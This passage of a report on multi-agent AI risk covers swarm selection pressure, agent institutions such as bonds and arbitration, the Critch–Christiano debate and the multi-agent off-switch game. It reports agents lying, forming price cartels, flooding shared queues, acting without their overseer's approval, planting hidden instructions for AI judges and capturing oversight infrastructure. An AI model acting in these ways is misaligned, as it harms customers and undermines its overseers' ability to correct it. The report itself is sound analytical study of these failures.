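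Anderson also questions a common assumption in safety cases, some of which rely on evidence that today's models do not secretly pursue the same harmful goal from one situation to the next. That evidence would not rule out a group of agents going wrong together because they had all read the same message or worked in the same compromised codebase. An agent could pass every test alone and then behave badly after contact with others.

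Anderson offers two explanations for such cases. Contact with the group may make each agent less aligned, or the agents may stay the same while the group is less aligned than its members. If contact changes the agents, developers can try to train them to resist bad influence, which is a fairly ordinary alignment task. If the agents stay the same, there may be nothing wrong with any single agent for a developer to fix.

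The evidence for this is still thin. One study that Anderson cites found that it is not currently difficult for developers to prevent harmful ideas from spreading between agents. All three of the incidents he discusses involved agents built on one developer's models. They support the claim that a group of agents can fail in ways that tests of individual agents miss, but they do not show how much worse these failures get when the agents come from different developers.

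*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, which contains the formal proof that safety does not compose, treats a system of agents as one bigger agent. This is useful for a company that governs all its own agents, because it can test and restrict the bigger agent like any other. When the agents come from several companies, the bigger agent has no developer that trained it, publishes a system card for it or can withdraw it.

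### When restraint loses

So far the argument has assumed a fixed population of agents. In *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, Bariach and Law (2026) ask how that population might change. They imagine a hundred fishing boats leaving harbour. The crews receive a radio warning about whales and an instruction to turn back, and 90 boats do. The other ten carry on and return with a full catch, while the crews that turned back earn nothing. They then ask how many boats will turn back next time.

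They expect agents to face the same pressure, with no harbourmaster, fines or reputations to limit it. An agent that keeps to its developer's values may lose business to one with different values or none. They call the result an *unruly swarm*, a population whose behaviour can't be predicted even if each member is aligned individually.

In a market, this could happen without anyone wanting a dishonest agent. Suppose 100 retailers use sales agents, and 90 of the agents refuse to mislead customers. The other ten mislead customers and earn more. Each month, one in ten of the retailers with an honest agent switches to a more profitable one. The number of honest agents falls from 90 to 81, then to 73, and after six months it is below 48. A safety case that was sound in the first month, when nine in ten agents were honest, is now out of date, even though no agent has changed its goals and no developer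 has released an update.

Developers may feel the same pressure when they train their models. According to Anderson, Claude began to lie, form cartels and refuse refunds in Vending-Bench Arena after Anthropic trained it for business tasks and to withstand hostile agents. The behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left this training out for Opus 4.8. This is good evidence that training can be a remedy, because the rules of the simulated market stayed the same. But a model without such training might be easier for other agents to exploit, so a developer that was alone in leaving it out could lose customers to one that kept it.

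Anderson also points out that if people shut down the misbehaving groups of agents they can find, those that remain will tend to be more persistent and better hidden. Tax inspectors and antivirus companies face a similar problem.

Defenders of the ordinary view have a reasonable answer to much of this. Governments have regulated fishing fleets with quotas and inspections, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect regulation to end races to cut corners. Bariach and Law partly agree. They still consider it essential to align individual agents, because an environment with more safe agents is likely to be safer, but they want society to invest as seriously in the conditions and incentives under which agents interact. Their argument shows why a developer's work is not enough, but it also means that much of the remedy is outside the developer's control.

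The argument also depends on unrestrained agents earning more. Bariach and Law use fishing boats as an analogy, but real markets sometimes reward honesty. A seller that cheats may lose its customers if they can recognise it and warn others. The danger is greatest where agents can change names easily and buyers cannot judge what they have bought. Regulators would also have less time to notice a trend towards unrestrained agents, because a retailer can switch its sales agent to another model in an afternoon, while a fishing fleet may take years to replace its captains.

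### How experts rate the risk

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk in three rounds from September to November 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. One category, multi-agent risks, covered conflict, collusion, cascading failures and selection pressures. Experts rated the severity only of risks in their own fields, and 109 of them counted multi-agent risks as part of their field.

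Neither multi-agent risks nor misalignment ranked among the five most severe risks, which were dangerous capabilities, competition between developers or states, weapons and cyberattacks, concentration of power, and false information. Still, the experts gave each of the 24 risks more than a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, even if governments and companies took practical, cost-effective precautions. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

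One expert described multi-agent systems as "more a catalyst of other risks" than a risk of their own. This expert thought that better transparency could deal with agents that invent their own languages, and that controls on each deployed system could prevent coordinated cyberattacks. On this view, the problem is neither distinct nor mainly a market failure, and most of it would go away if developers made single agents safer. Anderson's argument about monitoring directly challenges this, since controls on each system can miss an attack that someone has divided among several.

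If the catalyst view is right, a survey like this will understate how much the interactions matter. Suppose a group of agents makes a cyberattack ten times worse. An expert could reasonably count all the damage under cyberattacks and none under multi-agent risks. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their categories overlap and that the study imposed distinct labels on them.

Other experts were more worried. One feared that people would lose track of millions of interacting agents, and would by then depend on them too much to switch them off. The panelists were specialists in AI risk, and some had volunteered, so they may have been more concerned than the wider field. They also finished before the incidents of 2026. The study is therefore a fair record of what specialists believed in late 2025, but it does not establish whether the problem needs its own remedy.

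### The comparison with traffic

Carmakers cannot test a new car with every combination of other cars, drivers and weather, but that does not make traffic an alignment problem. They test the car in standard situations, watch for accidents once it is on sale and recall it if they find a fault. A safety case only has to show that the risk is low enough, and testing a good sample of situations can show that.

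This objection greatly weakens the argument from numbers, because nobody needs to test all 22,100 groups of three if a few hundred are typical of the rest. But sampling works only if today's encounters are a good guide to future encounters.

For cars it usually is. The mix of drivers on the road changes slowly, and their mistakes are mostly independent of one another. Very few drivers want to cause a crash, and almost none study a particular model of car to find a weakness they can profit from.

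An update can change every agent built on a model at the same time, and a seller's agent can gain from finding a weakness in a buyer's agent. Suppose a certain phrase makes a shopping agent accept any price, and the phrase turns up by chance in one of every 100,000 messages. A tester who sampled 1,000 ordinary conversations would almost certainly miss it and might call the agent safe, but a seller who discovered the phrase would use it every time.

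A developer or deployer could respond with guarantees that don't depend on the other agents. If software outside the model stops a shopping agent from spending more than $20 on an order, the limit holds whatever anyone says to the agent. The deployer can check this alone, without knowing the other agents' goals or how often they change. This may be enough assurance for many everyday purchases.

Guarantees of this kind mainly protect the agent's own principal and do little to prevent harm from agents acting as a group, such as price-fixing. Tight limits also make an agent less useful, so deployers will want to loosen them for larger purchases and longer negotiations, where mistakes cost more. The case for a distinct problem is strongest for agents that have broad powers, deal with strangers and can affect people outside the deal.

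Much of traffic safety also comes from outside the car. Drivers follow common rules, have licences and number plates, and answer to insurers and courts after a crash. Agents that interact on the open internet have few equivalents.

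## The view that agents need institutions of their own

Some researchers think the main problem is that agents lack institutions such as licences, number plates and courts. They accept that the harm takes the form of systemic risk, which people have long experience of containing. But the usual methods assume that everyone involved has a lasting identity and something to lose.

*An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) points out that human identity is a legal invention that emerged with the growth of trade and cities, when people began to deal with strangers. Access to the courts now depends on records such as birth registrations, and credit rating agencies could not work without them. AI agents have no equivalent, so a regulator that bans a dishonest sales agent cannot reliably recognise it when it comes back under another name.

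### Sandbox economies

The most detailed plan for such institutions comes from Google DeepMind. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) uses the term *sandbox economy* for a set of linked digital markets where AI agents trade with one another. People may design one, or it may grow by accident as companies adopt agents. Its *permeability* is how much it and the outside economy affect each other.

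Suppose a fault makes the buying agents in the drinks market bid prices far too high. If they pay directly from shoppers' bank accounts, people lose money within seconds. If they pay in a special currency, and a person has to approve large exchanges into dollars, most of the damage stays inside the market until someone has reviewed it. A completely sealed market would be useless, though, because shoppers could never receive the drinks.

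No single company can decide how permeable the agent economy will be. A retailer that kept its agent separate from the wider economy might lose sales to competitors whose agents traded freely, and the agent economy would remain about as permeable as before. Tomašev and colleagues therefore call permeability a collective property. They expect a vast and highly permeable agent economy to emerge by accident unless people coordinate. In practice, that would just mean agents taking part in the existing economy.

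Their plan also has to settle conflicts between people whose agents serve them faithfully. Two assistants trying to book the same holiday flat for different people could resolve this with a payment, as in Krier's bargains. For shared resources, such as computing time, Tomašev and colleagues borrow the philosopher Ronald Dworkin's idea of an auction in which everyone starts with the same amount of money.

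Suppose Ana and Ben each get 100 credits. Ana's agent wins a night on a fast computer for 70, and Ben's wins access to a dataset for 60. The outcome passes Dworkin's *envy test* if neither would swap their purchase and remaining credits for the other's. But a more capable agent may bid more cleverly with the same credits. If Ben's agent is the weaker one, he might not know that he has lost out. In Anthropic's Project Deal, as Baronchelli notes, people with the weaker model did not notice their disadvantage.

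Each agent in the economy would have an identifier that others can check cryptographically. Its reputation would consist of signed certificates called *verifiable credentials*. A marketplace might issue one to a seller's agent after 500 successful sales, and a new buyer's agent could then check the signature. The certificate is only as trustworthy as the marketplace that signed it. Other cryptographic methods would let a buyer's agent prove that it can afford a purchase without revealing its whole budget, information a seller could exploit.

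Equal credits would also tempt people to invent extra users, so anyone claiming credits might have to prove that they are a unique person, for example with an iris scan.

### A patchwork of agents

Three months later, some of the same researchers applied these ideas to artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that can do any task people routinely do. Most safety methods assume that AGI will arrive as a single system from one developer. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) suggests that it may first appear as a *patchwork*, a network of agents that have general intelligence only as a group.

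They give the example of four agents producing a financial report. One manages the job, a second finds company filings, a third extracts the figures, and a fourth writes code to analyse them. None could produce the report alone. If a network of agents could combine their skills in this way across enough kinds of work, it would amount to an AGI that no developer had built or tested, and people might not notice when it arrived.

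*Distributional AGI Safety* proposes four layers of defence: market rules, minimum safety standards for each agent, live monitoring and outside regulation. The market rules include trading halts and charges for harm to others. For example, an agent that filled a shared database with 95% redundant text would pay a high fee for making the database worse for everyone else. One layer can make up for another's failure only if the layers tend to fail for different reasons.

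Tomašev and colleagues think that a network of agents may be easier to govern than a single AGI, because people could regulate visible dealings between agents instead of trying to align an opaque system. This advantage exists only where someone records the dealings and people can understand them. Developers would also still have to do alignment work, since the plan requires each agent to be aligned and easy to interrupt before it enters the market.

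The plan offers one answer to the fishing-boat problem that Bariach and Law describe, in which those who show restraint lose business. Safety checks cost money and slow an agent down, so the market would award safety certificates that let careful agents charge more. This works only if buyers value the certificate. *Distributional AGI Safety* admits that it is not always possible to estimate the risks of a complex task in advance, and *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026), another plan for agent institutions, acknowledges that its measures against monopoly do not specifically address the problem.

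### Terms that nobody wrote

Baronchelli gives a political reason for building institutions. He starts with Thomas Hobbes's distinction between an *actor*, who acts for another person, and an *author*, who authorised the act and is bound by it. On this account, every purchase in the drinks market has an author, because each shopper authorised an agent to buy.

But thousands of purchases also produce a going price, standard refund terms and a shared idea of what counts as a serious offer. Nobody authorised these, but they limit what every later shopper can get. In 2011, two booksellers on Amazon used programs that tracked each other's prices, and the programs raised the price of a biology textbook to $23,698,655.93, which neither seller had chosen.

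Ordinary markets also produce terms that no one chose, such as the going rate for a plumber. But people haggle with plumbers, hear what their neighbours paid and complain when the rate seems unfair. Baronchelli expects people to see only the results of most dealings between agents. That would make bad terms harder to notice and challenge.

Hobbes's remedy for disorder was a single sovereign with authority over everyone. Baronchelli thinks we are more likely to get several sovereigns, with a few large platforms each governing their own agents tightly and nobody able to settle disputes between the platforms. He prefers to divide powers among different institutions, as markets do. For example, an exchange, a regulator and prosecutors each handled part of the response to the flash crash. He would judge any arrangement by whether a person harmed by what many agents did together can reach someone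 with the authority to put it right.

A single platform could probably act faster than three separate bodies. But if it also sold its own shopping agent, it would be judging complaints about its competitors, and a shopper who thought the judgment unfair would have nowhere else to take the complaint.

### The power to shut agents out

One power that platforms already use is the power to exclude. Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, object that websites can block or slow down people's agents, often in secret, under laws and terms of service written for cruder bots. By *normative infrastructure* they mean a widely accepted set of laws, norms and practices that governs agents' access to online services. They propose three principles:

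- *delegation*: people who may use a service should normally be able to send an agent to use it for them;
- *transparency*: agents should identify themselves and the people they act for, and platforms should disclose how they treat agents;
- *proportional restriction*: a platform may restrict agents only to prevent a concrete harm, and by the least restrictive means.

If a shopper sends an agent to compare drinks on ten websites, a site could limit how often the agent loads its pages, since some platforms told Pattison and colleagues that an agent may create 20 times as much traffic as a person. The site could not block the agent just to push the shopper towards its own agent. In March 2026 Wikipedia banned an agent built on Claude that had been editing and writing articles. Pattison and colleagues accept that ban, because a few hundred such agents could overwhelm the volunteers who check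 pages.

These principles are in tension with the sandbox plan. Tomašev and colleagues want barriers between agents and the rest of the economy, and would make anyone who wants to open one justify doing so, whereas Pattison and colleagues would require that justification from anyone who wants to close one. A platform could easily present a barrier that protects its profits as a safety measure, which is a good reason to let another body decide whether the barrier is justified. Both plans need agents to have identities, so that a website can tell a shopper's agent from a spammer's and admit only the shopper's.

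### A dispute, step by step

To see how the institutions would fit together, suppose a drinks retailer's agent pays another company's agent $400 to translate 2,000 product labels into French, and the translation omits nut warnings from 60 of them.

*Identity* comes first. Both agents have identifiers, and a registry links each one to a verified company. This deters a seller from cheating and returning under a new name, because the new identifier would lead back to the same company. It also lets the retailer find out which company to sue.

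Some people will not want to register their agents. Reid and colleagues point out that there is no obvious body to issue identities for agents that people run on their own computers, and that nobody can compel those people to get one in an open environment. As an incentive, the legal scholar Kevin Werbach proposes in *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) to give legal protections to deployers who register an agent's function, data access and degree of autonomy.

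*Reputation* is the next check. The retailer's agent looks at the translator's credentials from earlier customers before hiring it. A seller that expects to need good reviews later has a reason to do good work now. But *Tempting the Agent* (2026) notes that a better reputation may also bring an agent larger tasks and payments, so a trusted agent that plans to leave the market can gain more by cheating before it goes.

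A *bond* gives the seller a reason to do that last job properly, even if it no longer cares about its reputation. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) sets out a procedure in which the seller must deposit money with a neutral holder before it starts, and loses the deposit if it fails to do the work properly.

The right size for the bond depends on how often buyers catch bad work. Suppose a seller charges $400 for a translation that costs $300 to do carefully and nothing to do carelessly. Careful work then earns $100. If buyers catch half of all careless jobs and get their money back, a careless seller keeps $400 half the time and loses its bond the other half. With a $200 bond, careless work also earns $100 on average, so any larger bond makes careful work more profitable. If buyers catch only one careless job in ten, the bond has to exceed $2,600. Small firms might not be able to afford that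 for a $400 job.

Here the seller has deposited $300. The work counts as satisfactory unless the retailer *challenges* it within a fixed period and deposits a matching $300. The retailer's deposit deters false complaints, since a buyer that could challenge for free might demand a refund for every good translation. It may also deter honest buyers who cannot spare the money or do not trust the judges.

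The retailer's agent notices that the warnings are missing and files a challenge. If software cannot settle the dispute, a panel of human experts or AI agents decides it through *arbitration*. The panel rules for the retailer, which recovers its fee and deposit, and the seller forfeits its $300. Because the ruling depends on the quality of the work, neither side can profit just by refusing to back down. A lawsuit over $400 would probably cost both companies more than they could win.

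Arbitration requires the buyer to trust the judge instead of the seller. *SoK* (2026), a survey of security in trade between agents, warns that a seller might bribe the evaluator, or that one party might secretly run both the seller and the evaluator. Tomašev and colleagues therefore propose that independent bodies supply AI judges and test them strictly.

The last step is a *reputation update*, which can happen even after the challenge period ends. If the retailer had found the missing warnings a month later, it could not have claimed the bond, but the seller's score would still have fallen. This deters sellers from hiding faults until the deadline passes and gives them a reason to correct mistakes afterwards.

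The procedure works only if one of the two parties complains. A customer with a nut allergy is not a party to the contract, and sellers that fix prices have no reason to challenge each other. Bonds and arbitration therefore work well against cheating between agents, but not against harms to outsiders.

### Is this just regulation?

Anyone who sees the risk as ordinary can fairly ask what was new in that dispute, since online marketplaces already hold payments, publish ratings and settle complaints. Werbach models agent registration on corporate law, and Pattison and colleagues want new legislation and enforcement by the US Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers. Narayanan and Kapoor could support nearly all of these measures as ways to build resilience.

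The best reply is that regulators can only act against parties they can identify. A competition authority can fine a company because a register shows that the company exists and who runs it. Someone has to create the equivalent for agents before regulators can enforce existing rules against them, at least where nobody governs the whole environment. Having to build this first does not make the remedy a new kind of thing.

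Liability is harder to assign to groups. If 50 agents together cause a loss and none did anything wrong alone, there may be no obvious defendant. *Virtual Agent Economies* recommends that the law treat a coordinated system of agents as one accountable entity, much as it treats a company. This draws on the philosopher Christian List's idea of *group agency*, which Franklin and Rachman (2026), in *Q&A*, present as a possible way to think about swarms of agents. But a company has assets and directors, while a temporary group of agents from several developers may have neither. A court could collect from such a group only if its members had already deposited bonds or bought insurance.

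The two views also differ on timing. Narayanan and Kapoor expect society to have many chances to adapt as AI spreads. Tomašev and colleagues worry that common technical standards could make agents so easy to connect that the network grows faster than its safeguards. Krier, a co-author of *Distributional AGI Safety*, welcomes low transaction costs because they make bargains easy, but they would also shorten the time available to build courts and registries. Even so, *Virtual Agent Economies* recommends starting with supervised trials, such as running the energy grid of one university campus, a gradual approach that supporters of the ordinary view could easily accept.

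### Whether agents could capture the institutions

People who see a distinct alignment problem worry instead that capable agents may take control of the institutions meant to restrain them. An AI judge has to read what each side submits, and a submission can contain hidden instructions. Agents may also learn to stay just below the level of activity that triggers a trading halt. Tomašev and colleagues would keep some of those levels secret, as financial auditors do.

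They concede that their plan needs some central enforcement, and that powerful people, or a patchwork AGI itself, could capture it and then disable the safeguards or use them as weapons. They call for governors who are "accountable and incorruptible" but don't show how to meet that requirement.

Reid and colleagues call this danger *substrate capture*. Some agents gain outsized influence over the registries, marketplaces or reputation systems that all agents use, and that influence then reinforces itself. This can happen without a plot, since an agent with high ratings gets more work, and therefore more ratings, whether or not it is still the best. In an August 2026 report for the Australian government, they found that agents shaping or capturing their own infrastructure had "not yet been observed at scale", though they consider the idea theoretically sound.

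It does describe some smaller developments. In AI Village, a long-running experiment by the organisation Sage, agents built a public contact point for outside agents and added themselves to agent directories. The UK's AI Security Institute found that the share of certain published tools for agents that showed signs of AI authorship rose from 6% in early 2025 to 62% a year later. On Moltbook, a social network for agents, security researchers could identify only about 17,000 human principals behind more than 1.5 million agents. The first two cases show agents helping to build infrastructure, which falls well short of taking control of it. The Moltbook case mainly shows that a count of agents reveals little about how many people are behind them.

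The lack of large-scale cases is only mildly reassuring, because this infrastructure is still so immature that there is little to capture. Dividing powers, as Baronchelli recommends, would offer some protection, since an agent that deceived a registry would still have to deceive an arbitrator and a regulator. It would offer much less if all three relied on the same AI model, because one hidden instruction might work on all of them.

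## What can go wrong when every agent serves its own user faithfully

The rival views differ partly on how much would be left to fix if every developer aligned its own agents successfully. If very little would be left, ordinary alignment research on one agent at a time is the best remedy, and joint testing or new institutions would add little. Two researchers argued about this in 2021, when agents were far less capable, and later work has formalized part of their argument mathematically.

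### The production web

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch describes several ways that AI could wipe out humanity without any single person or system being the cause. In the main story, companies adopt software that does their managers' work, and those that refuse fall behind. The automated companies trade with one another faster than people can follow, and eventually form a "production web" that can run without anyone outside it. They sell plentiful, cheap goods, so nobody can show a court that consumers have been harmed. Even the companies' boards can't tell whether they are serving people or only keeping them happy. By the time people understand what is happening, they depend on the factories too much to shut them down, and the companies gradually use up the farmland, water and oxygen that people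 need.

Critch then changes the details. In one version software replaces the engineers before the managers, and in another the banks automate to keep up with the companies. The ending stays the same in each version, which illustrates what Critch calls a *robust and agent-agnostic* process, one that tends to play out whichever agents carry out the steps. A harmless example is a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If one of them stops to look in a shop window, the rest keep going and the straggler catches up, and it hardly matters who walks in front. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who advised Critch on the concept and comments online as tkgilbert, explains that the structure of a market, such as whether it has monopolies or unions, can account for such failures better than the choices of particular firms.

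In the production web, the process is the competitive pressure to produce more. Aligning or shutting down one company's AI would not stop it, because another company would take over the business. Critch therefore thinks it is arguably necessary both to reduce the pressure and to give each agent a strong preference against harming people.

### Christiano's reply

Paul Christiano replied in the comments that the stories would basically be resolved if each AI were aligned with its own user. He argued that an aligned company would also automate, join the web and produce as efficiently as it could, but would still hand the proceeds to its shareholders. If the air were running out, an aligned AI would tell the board and work as hard to secure oxygen for its owners as other AIs worked to secure electricity for their factories. Christiano asked at which step a faithful AI would act differently.

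Critch answered that the AI would be following the board's own instructions. At first it meets the board regularly, but the meetings slow the company down, so the board tells it to check in less often, even after the AI warns that its decisions will get worse. Every board wishes all the others would slow down too, but they fail to reach an agreement. Christiano replied that an AI that keeps its board content while drifting from what the board really wants is a central example of misalignment.

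Critch and Christiano disagree partly about what "alignment" means. Critch treats it as a matter of degree, and points out that 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is nowhere near 1. Christiano has the better case if alignment means sharing a principal's preferences over outcomes, as it does in this report. An AI that would let its owner suffocate to increase output does not share its owner's preferences, even if it has followed instructions. But a faithful AI can still end up in an outcome its owner hates if anything else it could do alone would make matters worse.

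A lot depends on how much a company would lose by holding back. Christiano thinks it would lose very little. Suppose most investors reinvest 99% of their income, while one reinvests 95% and spends the rest on living well. Christiano estimates that by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold, that investor's share would have fallen by only about half. Another commenter added that a few governments control a large share of the world's economy. If those governments had honest AI advisers, they would learn of the danger in time and have every reason to stop it.

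A commenter offered a better counterexample by adapting another of Critch's stories, about a sudden war between two countries with automated defences. In the new version, each country's AI sincerely tries to serve it but is bad at bargaining. Both AIs recommend threats of instant retaliation, the countries' leaders agree in good faith, and a crisis triggers the retaliation even though no one is misaligned. A sceptic replied that leaders were unlikely to hand over such decisions irreversibly to systems so bad at predicting the result. That may be true of nuclear weapons, but companies often trust software with pricing or purchasing before they know how it behaves in a dispute.

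Critch conceded that his stories described failures to bargain and that he should have said so more plainly. He wanted more work in existing fields that he thought safety researchers had neglected, not a new kind of research, and he would not have called those fields alignment. He also accepted that keeping people alive would take few resources in the long run, and that the stories would be much less plausible if either alignment or coordination improved enough. But he still believed that companies which ignored human values could gain a significant early lead, and that coordination among AIs differed from coordination among people in a way that mattered for human survival.

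Christiano expected aligned AIs to coordinate much as people do, and thought that better human institutions would usually help more than research on training AIs together. The alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy suggested that people could ask aligned AIs to design cooperative AIs. That would work only if the aligned AIs became good at designing cooperation before their own failures to cooperate did serious damage.

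Christiano agreed that an aligned system is not automatically good at bargaining. Agents can therefore serve their principals faithfully and still fail to get a good result for everyone. The two researchers differed mainly over how large this problem is.

### Two faithful agents and a job queue

Suppose two companies rent time on the same computing cluster, and each has an agent that submits its jobs. An agent can submit each job once, or it can flood the queue with copies to get its jobs run sooner, as agents have done in a case described in the next section. If both submit each job once, each company gets 10 jobs done in an hour. If only one floods the queue, its company gets 12 done and the other gets 2. If both flood it, the cluster wastes most of its time on copies and each company gets 4 done.

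Each agent pursues exactly its company's goal, which is to finish as many jobs as possible. If the other agent shows restraint, an agent finishes 12 jobs an hour by flooding and 10 by showing restraint too. If the other agent floods, it finishes 4 by flooding and 2 by showing restraint. So both agents flood. This is the only *Nash equilibrium*, an outcome in which no agent can do better by changing only its own behaviour. Together the companies finish 8 jobs an hour instead of the 20 they would finish if both agents showed restraint, even though neither agent is misaligned.

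Sourbut and colleagues prove a limit on how large such a loss can be. They measure welfare as an average over the principals, so on their measure the welfare regret here is 6, which is 10 minus 4. Their main theorem is:

ŵ⋆ − ŵ(σ) ≤ (4K/n) Σ m̂ᵢ(1 − IAᵢ) + r∗[(w₀ − w_ε) + (1 − CC)(w⋆ − w₀)] + R(σ)

Symbols with a hat describe the principals, and *w* and *m* without a hat describe the agents.

- *σ* is the set of strategies that the agents play, and *n* is the number of principals, each of whom has one agent.
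- *ŵ(σ)* is the principals' average payoff, and *ŵ⋆* is the highest average they could have had. The left side is therefore their welfare regret.
- *IAᵢ* is the individual alignment of agent *i*, from 0 to 1.
- *m̂ᵢ* and *mᵢ* are magnitudes. They measure how much is at stake for principal *i* and for agent *i* between good outcomes and bad ones.
- *K* is a constant that turns the distance between two sets of preferences into a limit on how far they can differ over any one outcome.
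- *w⋆* is the highest average payoff the agents could get, and *w₀* is the lowest they get in any Nash equilibrium.
- *w_ε* is the lowest they get if each agent may fall short of its best response by a fraction *ε*. An agent's individual capability is 1 − *ε*.
- *CC* is the agents' collective capability, from 0 to 1. It measures how much of the gap between *w₀* and *w⋆* they recover by cooperating, starting from *w_ε*.
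- *r∗* lies somewhere between the smallest and largest of the ratios *rᵢ* = *m̂ᵢ*/*mᵢ*.
- *R(σ)* is a remainder for cases where those ratios differ. For each agent, take the rescaled payoff it would have had in the principals' best outcome, subtract the one it gets under *σ*, and multiply by (*rᵢ* − *r∗*)*mᵢ*. *R(σ)* is the average of the results.

Most of these terms drop out in the queue example. Both agents are perfectly aligned, so the first term is 0. Neither makes mistakes, so *w_ε* equals *w₀*, which is 4. Agents and principals have identical payoffs, so every ratio is 1 and the remainder is 0. The agents do no better than the equilibrium, so *CC* is 0. That leaves (1 − 0)(10 − 4), or 6, which is exactly what the companies lose. If the agents could close half the gap, the loss would be at most 3.

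Misalignment could also cause substantial losses. If the two agents cooperated perfectly but each scored only 0.9 for alignment, the first term would allow an average loss of up to about 3.3 jobs, assuming we measure distance as Sourbut and colleagues do in their experiments and the agents' stakes are as large as their principals'. Critch and Christiano were each right about one term of this formula. Better alignment shrinks the first term but doesn't reduce the 6 lost jobs, while better cooperation does the reverse.

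### Whose gains count

Sourbut and colleagues found that perfect alignment and perfect cooperation do not guarantee the best result for the principals. That guarantee also requires *calibration*, meaning that the ratios *rᵢ* are all equal.

For example, suppose two researchers share a computer that can run only one job tonight. The first researcher's job is worth 3 to her, and the second's is worth 5 to him. Each agent wants its own researcher's job to run, so both are perfectly aligned. But the first agent's payoffs are on a scale twice as large, so its job counts for 6 when the agents look for the choice with the highest total. They run the first job, and the researchers get a total of 3 instead of 5. The deal isn't wasteful, since any change would make the first researcher worse off, but it gives her interests too much weight, as might happen if she had a much stronger negotiator.

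Sourbut and colleagues also construct games in which the agents have almost identical preferences, yet faithful and competent agents still lose nearly everything they could have gained. In other games they construct, the agents would do as well as possible if they never made mistakes, but even a tiny tendency to err can leave them close to the worst possible outcome. The proofs show that such games exist but not how common they are, and Sourbut and colleagues note that small mistakes do much less harm in many games.

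To get some idea of typical cases, Sourbut and colleagues generated 25 random games at a time, each with about ten outcomes. They varied one of the four measures and held the others at 0.9. The principals did better as each measure rose, but alignment mattered more than capability. The researchers attribute this difference to how easy it is to coordinate in small games. The result mildly supports Christiano's priorities, though randomly generated games are a poor model of a market.

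### When better cooperation does the harm

The payoffs from the queue also apply to a price war. Suppose two sellers' agents can keep prices high or undercut each other. If both keep prices high, each seller earns 10. If only one seller's agent undercuts, that seller earns 12 and the other earns 2. If both undercut, each seller earns 4. Unlike in the queue, there are also customers, who gain from low prices.

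| What the agents do | First seller | Second seller | Customers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep prices high | 10 | 10 | 3 | 23 |
| The first undercuts | 12 | 2 | 12 | 26 |
| Both undercut | 4 | 4 | 20 | 28 |

Faithful agents that cannot cooperate will undercut each other, just as they both flooded the queue. The sellers again lose 12, but the outcome is the best one for sellers and customers combined. If the agents learn to cooperate, the sellers gain 12 and the customers lose 17, partly because some customers stop buying.

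The theorem remains true, but somebody has to decide who counts as a principal before using it to judge whether the agents have cooperated well. If only the sellers count, regret is zero when prices are high. If we add the customers as a third principal, with an agent that simply buys, average regret is about 1.7 when prices are high and zero in the price war.

If two agents expect to meet every hour, each can promise to show restraint only as long as the other does. An agent that cheats then gains 2 once and loses 6 every hour afterwards. An agent that can recognise its partner, keep a promise and punish cheating will keep the queue in order but also keep prices high. A developer that trained its agents to be more cooperative in general would therefore help the cluster's users and hurt the shoppers.

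A developer could try to train agents to cooperate only where outsiders would not suffer, but the agents would often have to work out who the outsiders were and what they stood to lose. Competition law already makes much of this distinction for companies. It bans rivals from agreeing on prices but lets them agree on many other things, such as how to share a loading bay. This part of the problem supports the view that the risks are ordinary systemic ones, since the hard question is which agreements to allow, and people have long had to answer it.

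### Accepting correction alone but not together

Besides failing their principals by not cooperating, agents can lose their corrigibility, or readiness to accept correction and shutdown. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) compares an incorrigible AI to a crafty employee who uses legal technicalities or manipulates colleagues to avoid ever being fired.

The standard model of why an agent would defer to its overseer comes from *The Off-Switch Game* (2017). An agent has an action in mind but does not know how much its overseer would value it. It can act at once, switch itself off, or wait for the overseer to decide. Suppose the action is equally likely to be worth 10 or −6. Acting at once is worth 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the agent waits, a sensible overseer will approve the action only if it is good, so waiting is worth 5 on average.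 The agent defers because it is uncertain and trusts the overseer to know better.

Waiting is less attractive if the overseer makes mistakes. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, calculate when an agent stops deferring. They assume that its beliefs about the action's value follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and that β measures how erratic the overseer is. The agent waits if μ is between −σ²/(2β) and σ²/(2β). If σ and β are both 1, it waits as long as it expects the action to be worth between −0.5 and 0.5. If it expects more than that, it acts without asking, and if it expects less, it switches itself off.

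In the paper's next example, a firm is considering two advertising campaigns, each with its own agent, and one marketing manager oversees both agents. If both campaigns run, they share the budget, and the result is worth 40% of the first campaign's value plus 60% of the second's. Each agent expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other to be worth −0.48. If the other agent is switched off, each prefers waiting (worth 0.49) to running its campaign (worth 0.48), so each is corrigible by itself.

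When both agents are present, each launches its campaign without asking the manager. An agent that waits gives the manager a chance to run only the other campaign, which the waiting agent expects to lose money. If the second agent launches, the first expects −0.10 from launching too and −0.18 from waiting. If the first launches, the second expects 0.10 from launching and 0.03 from waiting. Launching is therefore the better choice for each agent when the other launches, and no other pair of choices is stable. Anderson's warning about corrigibility rests on this result.

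The margins in this example are small, and 0.48 is close to the limit of 0.5, but the same formulas give a similar result well inside the limit. If each agent expects 0.35 from its own campaign and −0.35 from the other, both launching is still an equilibrium, though it may no longer be the only one. The failure comes from how far each agent rates its own plan above the other's.

Agrawal and colleagues also prove that the failure cannot happen if the values add up, so that running both campaigns is worth exactly the sum of running each alone. In that case, any number of agents that would each defer alone will also defer together. A company could use this result by giving its own agents tasks that barely affect one another, but it can't choose the tasks of a competitor's agents, which are in the market to affect its sales.

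The proof that corrigibility can fail rests on several assumptions:

- One person oversees both agents, and everyone receives the same payoff.
- The agents choose at the same moment and cannot talk to each other.
- Each knows what the other believes, and neither changes its mind as a result.
- Either agent can act without permission.

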